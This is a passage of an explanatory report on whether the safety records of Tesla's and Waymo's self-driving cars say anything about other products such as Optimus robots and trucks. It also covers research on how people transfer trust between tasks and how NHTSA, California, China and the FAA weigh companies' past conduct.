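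crash rate with a supervisor = rate of dangerous mistakes × share the human misses

When a company publishes only the crash rate, outsiders have to work out two numbers from one. The systems in this invented example have the same record under supervision.

| | Dangerous mistakes per million miles | Share the driver catches | Crashes per million miles with a driver | Crashes per million miles without one |
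|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 10 | 98% | 0.2 | 10 |
| System B | 1 | 80% | 0.2 | 1 |

If every one of these crashes injured someone, System A alone would be about three times as dangerous as Austin's human drivers by Waymo's benchmark, and System B would be less than a third as dangerous. Drivers would quite plausibly catch a smaller share of B's mistakes, because people stop paying attention to software that rarely fails.

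Tesla's safety statistics count collisions, so they leave out the times a driver took over and no collision followed. Even a full count of takeovers would need sorting by reason, since drivers also take over because they are impatient or want a different lane.

The company could sort the takeovers by simulating each one with the software left in control. Waymo warns that replaying the recording is not enough, because the surrounding cars then carry on as they did, whatever the simulated car does. The simulated drivers have to react, so the result depends on how well the company has modelled them. Some uncertainty would remain, but such a study would be far more useful than collision figures from another billion miles.

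Some human help is never recorded as a takeover. A driver may touch the accelerator when the car hesitates at a junction, or leave the system off in fog. A pedestrian may step back because they have caught the driver's eye. Waymo is describing this kind of help when it says that humans can "unconsciously smooth over" new situations.

Stuck cars are a good example. When a supervised car gets stuck, the driver soon drives it away, so billions of supervised miles contain little data on how a car should free itself. The Cybercab has no steering wheel, so nobody inside can drive it away. At the shareholder meeting on 3 December, Musk said that for now Tesla's own employees have to free such cars remotely, because the software that would let owners do so isn't ready yet, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). He also said that Tesla would sell a few Cybercabs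 that month.

Supervised driving is still valuable for building a driverless car. Each necessary takeover points to a mistake engineers can study, and a fleet the size of Tesla's must produce a great many. But supervised driving is much better for finding faults than for proving that none are left.

### Tesla's argument for Optimus

Tesla extends the same reasoning to Optimus, its humanoid robot. On the July call, Elluswamy said that the robot uses "the same end-to-end strategy that drives FSD, pixels in, controls out". He said he was very confident in Optimus because the team that wrote the recent versions of the driving software now works on it too. He had earlier called the robotaxis' 380,000 unsupervised miles "a huge validation of Tesla's entire AI approach".

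This argument about methods and people has some force. Engineers who have trained one large network to control a machine from camera images have learned things that will help them train another, and Tesla develops the software for its cars and robots on the same computing cluster in Texas. But the taxis' record is too short to show that they were safer than human drivers, so it can hardly validate a robot.

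| | Tesla's cars | Optimus | How much carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software method | One network from camera images to controls | The same, from the same team | Most of it |
| Chips | Tesla's own | Tesla's own, with the new AI5 due around April 2027 | Most of it |
| Training data | Cars recording their own driving | Video of people, demonstrations, robots practising | Little |
| Movement | Steering, accelerating, braking | Hands, arms, legs and balance | Little |
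| Contact | Avoids touching anything | Has to handle objects and work near people | Little |
| After a fault | Can usually brake and stop | May fall over | Little |
| Crash reports | NHTSA requires them | NHTSA's order doesn't apply | None |

The difference in data may matter most. When a person drives a Tesla, the car records how far they turned the wheel and how hard they braked, the same actions the software has to take. A video of a factory worker fitting a part shows how the worker's hands moved but not how hard they gripped, and it contains no commands for a robot's motors. Elluswamy described any remaining differences between people and the robot as minor, and expects robots to overcome them by practising.

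Musk acknowledged in October that Tesla has no fleet of robots collecting data as its cars do. Tesla therefore plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practise in what it calls the Optimus Academy (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). The robots will learn first from human data and then by trial and error, in simulation and in the real world (胡, 2026, *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表*). Even 20,000 robots would be about one for every 87 cars with a subscription.

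Driving software also learns to avoid contact, but a humanoid robot has to touch things to be useful. It has to grip a glass firmly enough to hold it without breaking it, and cameras don't measure force. Stopping is also harder for a robot on two legs, because it needs working motors to stay upright, while a car with a fault can usually brake and wait. Musk told investors in July that a robot that breaks down is 70 kilograms of machine that has "flopped over" and that somebody has to carry out.

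All this makes it hard to decide how much weight to give Tesla's driving record in judging Optimus. An analyst can count a fraction of one car's miles toward another car's record, but a robot's record isn't measured in miles. Outsiders will also know less about Optimus's failures than about the cars'. American employers must tell the workplace-safety regulator when a worker dies or is hospitalized after an accident, but those reports don't include how many hours the robots worked or how often they dropped something.

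### Optimus at the end of 2026

In January 2025 Musk predicted that Tesla would build roughly 10,000 Optimus robots that year. Tesla missed the target, and a year later he admitted that none were doing useful work in its factories, according to Electrek.

Tesla then increased production from a few dozen robots a week in the spring of 2026 to several hundred a week in August, according to *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026), which summarises a report by the technology news site The Information. The hands were fragile, and suppliers struggled to maintain the quality of their parts. Tesla used most of the robots for testing and collecting data. Those in its factories worked in tightly controlled, supervised areas on tasks that engineers had programmed in advance, and could not generalize to other tasks.

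On 21 October Tesla announced that it had begun producing Optimus robots on its high-volume line in Fremont, California, where it used to build the Model S and Model X. According to 胡, Tesla called them its first production-quality robots and said its manufacturing process was suitable for a commercial product. A month earlier, The Information had reported that the robots then coming off the line were not the version Tesla intends to sell. Both may be right, because Tesla could have a suitable manufacturing process before it has a final design. 易 (2026) notes in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* that Tesla disclosed no figures for output, orders or revenue.

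Musk now expects to deliver robots to other companies around the end of 2027, once Tesla has solved problems with the hands, the AI and durability, including making sure a robot doesn't wear out after a month. He said reaching the planned 20,000 a week would take at least a year. At the December shareholder meeting he gave a similar date, the fourth quarter of 2027, for a useful robot made at scale.

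In July Elluswamy said that Optimus, like the driving software, should "work broadly", doing whatever people asked. So far the robots cannot do this. Tesla's cars can attempt almost any road in the country, but in September the robots in the company's factories were still following programmed routines under supervision. They may improve fast once thousands of them are practising, but their first working hours will also be supervised, and will have the same gaps as the cars' supervised miles.

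Musk said in July that the impressive robot demonstrations online were pre-programmed or remotely controlled. In October he promised a video, within a month or two, of Optimus doing tasks that nobody had programmed. That would be more interesting than a scripted routine, but Tesla would still choose the tasks and which takes to show. A success rate over a few thousand attempts at tasks chosen by someone outside Tesla would be much better evidence.

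### Other companies that cross over

XPeng, a Chinese electric-car maker, makes much the same argument as Tesla. In November 2025 it presented one AI model and its own chips as the common basis for its cars, its planned robotaxis and a humanoid robot called Iron. Iron walked so naturally that some viewers thought there was a person inside, so XPeng's staff cut open its leg to show the machinery. This showed that Iron was a machine, but not what work it could do.

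Lambert thinks that XPeng and Boston Dynamics, a robot maker owned by the car company Hyundai, look at least as far along as Tesla, and that all three face the same problems. Boston Dynamics is a problem for the shared-technology argument because it didn't learn to build walking robots from cars. It had been building them for decades when Hyundai bought control of it in 2021. If a company can get that far without a huge fleet of self-driving cars, the fleet is probably less of an advantage in robotics than Tesla suggests.

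Trucks should be an easier step than robots because they, like taxis, drive on roads. Waymo ran a trucking unit, Waymo Via, alongside its taxis, then closed it in 2023 to concentrate on the taxis, according to a timeline in *Waymo*, an online guide to the company's technology. The closure suggests that adapting the software to trucks cost enough that Waymo had to choose between the two, but it doesn't prove that the software failed to transfer, since taxis may have been the better business.

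If Waymo went back to trucks, its taxi record would be good evidence about the company's testing and its ability to recognise pedestrians, but rather poor evidence about how a heavy vehicle would perform at 65 miles an hour. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers covers passenger vehicles on city streets, whereas a loaded truck takes much longer to stop, bends in the middle and spends most of its time on freeways. In JD Power's 2026 study, 43 per cent of vehicle owners thought self-driving semi-trucks less safe than those with human drivers.

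### How people carry trust between tasks

Most people judge machines by what they see them do, rather than by how much technology they share. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) studied how watching a machine do one task changes trust in its ability to do another. They recruited 32 people, with an average age of 24, through advertisements, mostly around a university campus. The machines were a Fetch, a one-armed research robot working in a laboratory laid out like a small flat, and a self-driving car in virtual reality.

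Participants first sorted twelve tasks by type and difficulty. The robot's tasks were fetching objects and navigating a room, and the car's were parking and handling junctions and lane merges. Each person rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the machine on three of the tasks. They then watched it attempt two other tasks, succeeding at both or failing at both, and rated the three again.

Trust transferred most between similar tasks. After people watched the robot do a household task, their trust in it for another task of the same type differed by an average of 0.28 points from their trust in it for the task they had watched. For a task of the other type, the average difference was 1.78 points. Watching the robot fetch a bottle still changed people's opinion of its ability to cross a room, but less than it changed their opinion of its ability to do similar tasks.

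Task difficulty also mattered. People who saw the car succeed at a task generally trusted it with easier tasks too, but the success did much less for their trust in it with harder ones. In the driving experiment, the gaps in trust were 1.25 points for easier tasks and 2.43 for harder ones. After a failure, distrust seemed to spread more readily to harder tasks than to easier ones, but that result was too weak to rely on.

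Soh and colleagues turned these findings into a mathematical model. Older models treat trust in a machine as a single number, while theirs gives each person a different level of trust for each task. One version uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method in which learning about one point also shifts expectations about nearby points. Here the points are tasks, and the model learns from people's ratings which tasks they treat as close together. If everything a person has seen is of one task, A, a simplified version is

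new score for B = old score for B + similarity of A and B × change in the score for A

The similarity runs from 0 to 1, and a task that looks hard starts with a low score. Trust is the share of a bell curve that lies below the score, so a score of 0 means 50 per cent trust. This simplified version leaves out how unsure the person is. In this invented example, a run of good robotaxi rides raises someone's score for city driving by 1.5.

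| Task | Similarity to city driving | Trust before | Trust after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving in a city | 1 | 50% | 93% |
| Driving on a freeway | 0.8 | 42% | 84% |
| Folding laundry, by the same company's robot | 0.1 | 16% | 20% |

The person has good reason to trust the taxi more and almost no reason to trust the robot more, and the model reproduces that. But the model uses similarity as the person sees it. If they heard that the robot follows the same strategy as the car, and this raised the similarity from 0.1 to 0.5, their trust in its folding would double to 40 per cent, even though the robot had not changed.

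People may also be wrong about which task is harder. A child can fold a towel but can't drive, so someone may assume that a company whose cars can drive across Austin can easily make a robot that folds towels. The car's success would then readily increase their trust in the robot, because people extend trust from hard tasks to easy ones. But folding towels may well be harder for machines than driving, since Tesla's cars drive themselves while its engineers are still working on the robot's hands. Participants in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments made a similar mistake when they expected a chatbot to find the same mathematics problems hard as people do.

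Soh and colleagues' models predicted people's trust in unfamiliar tasks better than older models did. But nobody in the experiments was at risk, each person saw only two demonstrations, and the researchers deliberately left out catastrophic failures, the kind that matter most for robotaxis. They also ran the household and driving experiments separately, so nobody who had just watched the car was asked about the household robot.

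### Trust by use

People's trust also depends on what they stand to lose, even when the machine and the task stay the same. In JD Power's study, high trust fell from 54 per cent for a trip across town to fetch food to 31 per cent for one with children aboard, though the driving is much the same. A model based only on the similarity of the driving would not predict that gap. When JD Power asked about barriers to adoption, 60 per cent named personal safety and 58 per cent named the handling of emergencies.

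Trust in humanoid robots will probably vary even more from task to task. Tesla plans to start with industrial jobs that are dangerous, repetitive or continuous, where a mistake may mean no more than a dropped box. Lifting a frail person out of a bath uses some of the same hardware, but few people would accept a robot doing it just because they were happy with its industrial work, and Tesla's driving record would give them even less reason to.

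No published survey seems to have asked whether a company's driving record changes trust in its robots. All seven subjects in JD Power's index concern vehicles. The simplest test would be to repeat Soh and colleagues' experiment, but show people a self-driving car and then ask how much they trust a robot. Only some of them would be told that one company makes both. In Tesla's case, opinions of the company could easily hide any effect of its driving record, since its reputation fell sharply while its driving software was improving.

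## How regulators use a company's past record

Regulators can demand test results, internal documents and crash videos that riders never see, so they should be better than the public at judging whether one product's record is relevant to another. In the United States, though, they have few chances to act on that judgement before a new vehicle is on the road.

### Who decides what

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal performance standards, and no official approves a new car before it goes on sale. NHTSA sets the standards and investigates if it doubts that a vehicle meets them, according to its announcement of the Cybercab inquiry. The standards cover equipment such as brake pedals, mirrors and lights, and none tests how well software drives. A maker whose vehicle can't meet a standard may apply for an exemption, but the law then caps production at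 2,500 vehicles a year, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026).

When NHTSA suspects a defect, it usually starts with a preliminary evaluation. It may then open an engineering analysis, a deeper study it must begin before it can seek a recall. If a problem continues after a recall, NHTSA can open a recall query to find out whether the repair worked. NHTSA uses an audit query to check whether a company met a legal duty, such as certifying a vehicle properly or reporting crashes on time.

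States decide who may drive on their roads, and many ask for much less than California does.

| Decision | Who makes it | How earlier conduct can count |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying a new vehicle | The maker | It doesn't, because nobody outside the company has to agree |
| Opening an inquiry | NHTSA | Staff can take it into account |
| Exempting a vehicle from a standard | NHTSA | The agency must find that the exemption is in the public interest, and can attach conditions |
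| Setting a fine | NHTSA | Federal law lists penalties from the past five years among the factors |
| Permitting driverless service | Some states | California can suspend a permit if the company misrepresented its safety, as it did with Cruise |

A bad record with driver assistance can't stop a company from certifying a robotaxi, but it can make NHTSA quicker to ask questions and help it choose what to ask.

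### Questions before Tesla's robotaxi launch

Since October 2024 NHTSA has been investigating how Tesla's driver assistance copes with glare, fog and airborne dust. It opened the investigation after receiving reports of four crashes under the Standing General Order. By March 2026 it had identified nine, one of them fatal, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes it reviewed, the software did not detect that its cameras were impaired, or warned the driver only just before impact. Tesla reported the fatal crash seven months after it happened and began developing an update the day after reporting it. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Tesla also said that limits in its data kept it from identifying such crashes consistently, so NHTSA suspects there were more.

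On 8 May 2025, about six weeks before Tesla's robotaxis began carrying passengers, NHTSA raised the same problem with the new product. In *Information Request ID PE24031-02* (2025), it reminded Tesla of the open inquiry and noted that the company was building its robotaxi from its driver assistance system. It asked how the two systems differed, whether Tesla was using data from customers' cars to test the robotaxi, and what a robotaxi would do if fog or glare appeared during a ride.

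Here NHTSA openly relied on the earlier record, with good reason. Tesla had said that the robotaxi's system came from the earlier one, and a camera problem that a human driver sometimes failed to catch would matter more with no human driver. The agency asked for evidence that the robotaxi did not have the fault, rather than assuming that it did.

The letter did not delay the launch, which came on 22 June, three days after Tesla's deadline to reply. Insurance Journal (2025) described such requests as routine but said that unsatisfactory answers could delay Tesla. NHTSA sent more questions on 1 July, which Tesla answered in meetings at the end of the month. Bloomberg's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025) reported that Tesla asked for confidential treatment and that no public version of the answers exists, so outsiders can't tell whether the agency was satisfied.

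In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the visibility inquiry to an engineering analysis covering 3.2 million cars, as Chakraborty (2026) reports. In July it asked for all the material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Tesla had begun removing radar from its cars in 2021, and the agency thinks the document may show what Tesla understood about the limits of relying on cameras alone. That would also be relevant to the robotaxis, which drive without radar.

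Two other inquiries rest on newer evidence. One concerns cars that ran red lights or entered opposing lanes with driver assistance on. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) for that inquiry cites 62 complaints, 14 reports filed under the agency's crash-reporting order and four media reports. The agency defined the system to include every name Tesla has sold it under, so that renaming the software would not separate it from its past record.

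The other inquiry is about Tesla's conduct. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA said that Tesla had filed numerous reports several months or more after the crashes. A software fault may or may not carry over to the next product, but the same company files the crash reports for all its products. If the late reports came from a general weakness in how Tesla tracks crashes, its robotaxi figures would deserve less confidence too, but those figures might be fine if the cause was a narrow technical problem with customers' cars.

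### California and the name "Autopilot"

California's case was about what Tesla had told buyers. In December 2025 an administrative law judge found that calling a driver-assistance feature "Autopilot" was misleading and broke state law. Electrek (2026) reports that the judge wrote that the name followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days.

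California's DMV accepted the findings but softened the penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the sales suspension took effect (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*). Tesla had already changed the name "Full Self-Driving" to make clear that a driver must supervise. It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and in February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla would avoid suspension (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). Electrek reports that Tesla had dropped Autopilot as a product throughout the United States in January.

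The DMV relied only on Tesla's past statements about the product in the case, but the proposed sales suspension would have stopped Tesla from selling any car in California, even to people who had no interest in the software. The threat evidently worked, though Tesla only had to change its wording, and drivers who had learned to trust the old name didn't necessarily start paying more attention.

The DMV also issues driverless permits, so a finding that Tesla misled buyers about what its software could do would be relevant to any application Tesla made for one. The fact that Tesla corrected the problem within the deadline would also be relevant.

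### The Cybercab inquiry

NHTSA opened an audit query into the Cybercab on 3 September 2026, the day the car entered service, and announced it the next day. The query covers about 1,000 cars, according to Electrek. Tesla certified that the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, meets every federal standard. WardsAuto reports that NHTSA wants to know how much that certification relied on Tesla deciding that some standards don't apply to a car without those parts.

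The agency's stated reasons all concerned the new vehicle. Its announcement does not mention Tesla's driver assistance, and according to the filing quoted by Electrek, "public information" prompted the audit. Zoox's experience also suggests that Tesla's history wasn't the reason. Zoox certified its own robotaxi without human controls in 2022, and NHTSA questioned that certification too. After about two years of stalemate, Zoox agreed to apply for an exemption, which it received in the summer of 2026. Zoox got much the same treatment as Tesla, although it had sold no driver-assistance software and had no dispute over names.

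Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, saw the audit as a sign that the agency was "super frustrated with Tesla", according to Techdirt's *Musk’s Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (2026). She explained that the Zoox case had already shown every company what NHTSA expected. On that reading, Tesla was in trouble more for ignoring the Zoox precedent than for anything it had done with its earlier products.

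Good relations with NHTSA did not protect Tesla in the dispute over the Cybercab. Tesla's engineering chief, Lars Moravy, had told investors that the company had "a great relationship" with the agency's administrator and had been open about the Cybercab for years, which may be true. NHTSA is rewriting the standards in ways that could eventually settle the dispute in Tesla's favour, but it says the existing rules apply until it finishes.

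The audit concerns the certification, so even if it finds no problems, it will not show that the Cybercab drives safely. The visibility inquiry is more relevant to driving safety, although it formally covers driver assistance. Tesla says the Cybercab uses the same models as the Model Y, so if NHTSA finds a defect in how the software handles glare, it will have good reason to check whether the Cybercab shares it.

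### Waymo's school-bus recall

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus shows flashing red lights and extends its stop arm. In Atlanta in the autumn of 2025, someone filmed a Waymo car driving around a school bus while children were getting off. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation that October and inferred that there had probably been other incidents, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. Waymo uses the same mileage as evidence that its cars are safe.

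Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what others would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on. Waymo updated all the cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

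The Austin school district documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving during pick-up and drop-off times. Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would do so. Waymo declined because it believed its software update was enough, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

Even after the update, a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, and it asked a remote assistant whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally. The update may have fixed the fault Waymo had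 found but left another way for its cars to make the same mistake.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its evaluation with a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)). The agency will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

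NHTSA says most of the Waymo school bus incidents it counted came after the software fix, but the rate per mile may still have fallen, because the cars drove much further after the fix. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks, or roughly 18 million miles. In the 35 or so school weeks between the fix and the agency's query, Waymo's cars probably drove about 105 million miles, including some by newer cars that the query doesn't cover. If 60 per cent of the incidents came after the fix, the rate per mile would have fallen by about three-quarters. But if NHTSA's count ends in March, the same split would mean a fall of only about a quarter. Outsiders can't work out the actual change because the agency treats the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

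Waymo responds that it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March. This is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation. Education Week (2026) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January that the cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week. Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that Waymo cited its low rate of injury crashes with pedestrians when it announced the recall.

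The pedestrian record is still accurate after the failed repair, because cars that pass buses without hitting anyone add nothing to a crash count. But that count is a poor defence of the illegal passes. By the rule of three, even 100 of them without a collision would show only that the chance of hitting someone is probably below 3 per cent each time, which is far too high when children are at risk.

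The failed repair reduces the credit Waymo deserves for its testing. The fault appeared in a new release after more than 100 million driverless miles, so those miles had not shown that the release was safe around buses. Waymo noticed the first incident within days of the wide rollout and found a cause within weeks, which is in its favour. It then judged the update sufficient, but violations continued. NHTSA therefore has good reason to want data from the months after Waymo's next announced fix.

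NHTSA is investigating a more serious event separately from the school bus incidents. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA opened a new evaluation and is examining how the cars are meant to behave near schools at drop-off time. The crash and the school bus incidents have different immediate causes, but if both turn out to reflect too little caution around children, treating them separately could hide the pattern.

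None of this has stopped Waymo from growing. California approved its latest expansion in August 2026 while the federal school-bus inquiry was still open.

### China's limits on advertising

A regulator can also respond to one company's crash by restricting the whole industry. On 29 March 2025 an SU7, an electric car made by the phone company Xiaomi, hit a barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, killing three university students. Its driver assistance had been on until seconds before the impact. On 16 April China's industry ministry called in about 60 car industry representatives. It told them not to exaggerate what driver assistance can do, to stop testing unfinished software on customers, and to avoid terms such as "autonomous driving" in their advertising.

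The ministry had started work on the limits before Xiaomi's crash. On 28 February, a month before the crash, it and the market regulator issued a notice that told carmakers not to exaggerate and tightened control of software updates. The April meeting was officially about carrying out that notice. The crash probably made the ministry act faster and more firmly, and it certainly made carmakers pay attention.

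The limits also didn't depend on other companies' software sharing Xiaomi's faults. Drivers who believe that a Level 2 car drives itself may stop watching the road, whoever made the car. That makes an industry-wide ban on misleading words easier to justify than an order for every company to stop testing. California had reached a similar view of such words, but it acted against one company and took years to do so.

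### Boeing after the 737 MAX

Aviation shows what a regulator can do when it must approve a product in advance. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on its behalf, and two Boeing pilots had misled the agency about the software.

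Boeing was also developing the 777X, a much larger aircraft with a different design. In May 2021 the FAA refused to let Boeing begin the stage of flight testing in which FAA pilots take part. It gave reasons specific to the 777X. The aircraft had pitched without a command from the pilots during a test flight in December 2020, and the agency thought the data and software were not ready. The FAA did not allow that stage to begin until July 2024. Boeing first planned to deliver the 777X in 2020, but by October 2025 it had delayed delivery until 2027.

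The MAX was only one cause of that delay. The 777X had engine trouble in 2019 and cracked parts in 2024, and the pandemic reduced demand for large aircraft. Congress tightened certification for every manufacturer in December 2020, so any new airliner would have faced more scrutiny.

Boeing's past conduct most clearly affected its authority to certify its own work. In 2022 the FAA renewed that authority for three years instead of five, to make sure that Boeing carried out the improvements the agency had required. The FAA still judged the 777X on its own test flights and data.

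NHTSA has no equivalent power, because carmakers have the right to certify their own vehicles without the agency's permission. If NHTSA loses confidence in a company, it can send more letters and open more audits, but it can't take over certification.

### For and against using past conduct

When a new product has little record of its own, regulators can learn from the company's past conduct. The engineers who wrote a crash report late or declared a repair finished too early may well be working on the next product. Dishonesty can also carry over, so Volkswagen's emissions cheating gave officials a fair reason to check its other cars.

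When regulators consider past conduct, they also give companies a reason to behave well. Cruise's fines were tiny compared with what General Motors had spent on the business. The risk that a misleading report will slow every later application deters companies much more than a fine of that size.

Regulators who rely on a company's past record may penalize a product for faults it doesn't share. The name "Autopilot" doesn't affect whether a Cybercab can stop for a pedestrian. A poor record can also reflect how much a company drives or how fully it reports its crashes. A newcomer with 50 cars will have a clean record because it has driven so little.

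A good record can also mislead regulators. If they had accepted Waymo's pedestrian figures as an answer to the school-bus problem, they would have excused a fault that those figures didn't measure. Wide discretion to judge a company's character makes it easier for officials to favour a friend or punish an enemy. This is a worry with Tesla, whose chief executive worked in the administration that oversees NHTSA.

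These objections are strongest when a regulator uses past conduct to decide whether a product is safe, and much weaker when it uses past conduct to decide how much evidence to ask for. In its May 2025 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for proof that its next product could handle a known problem in an earlier one. Such a request delays an honest company with a sound product by some time, but it also makes a company with something to hide answer a question it would rather avoid. The approach still depends on the regulator getting an answer and being willing to act on it, and in Tesla's case the public has seen neither the answers nor any decision based on them.
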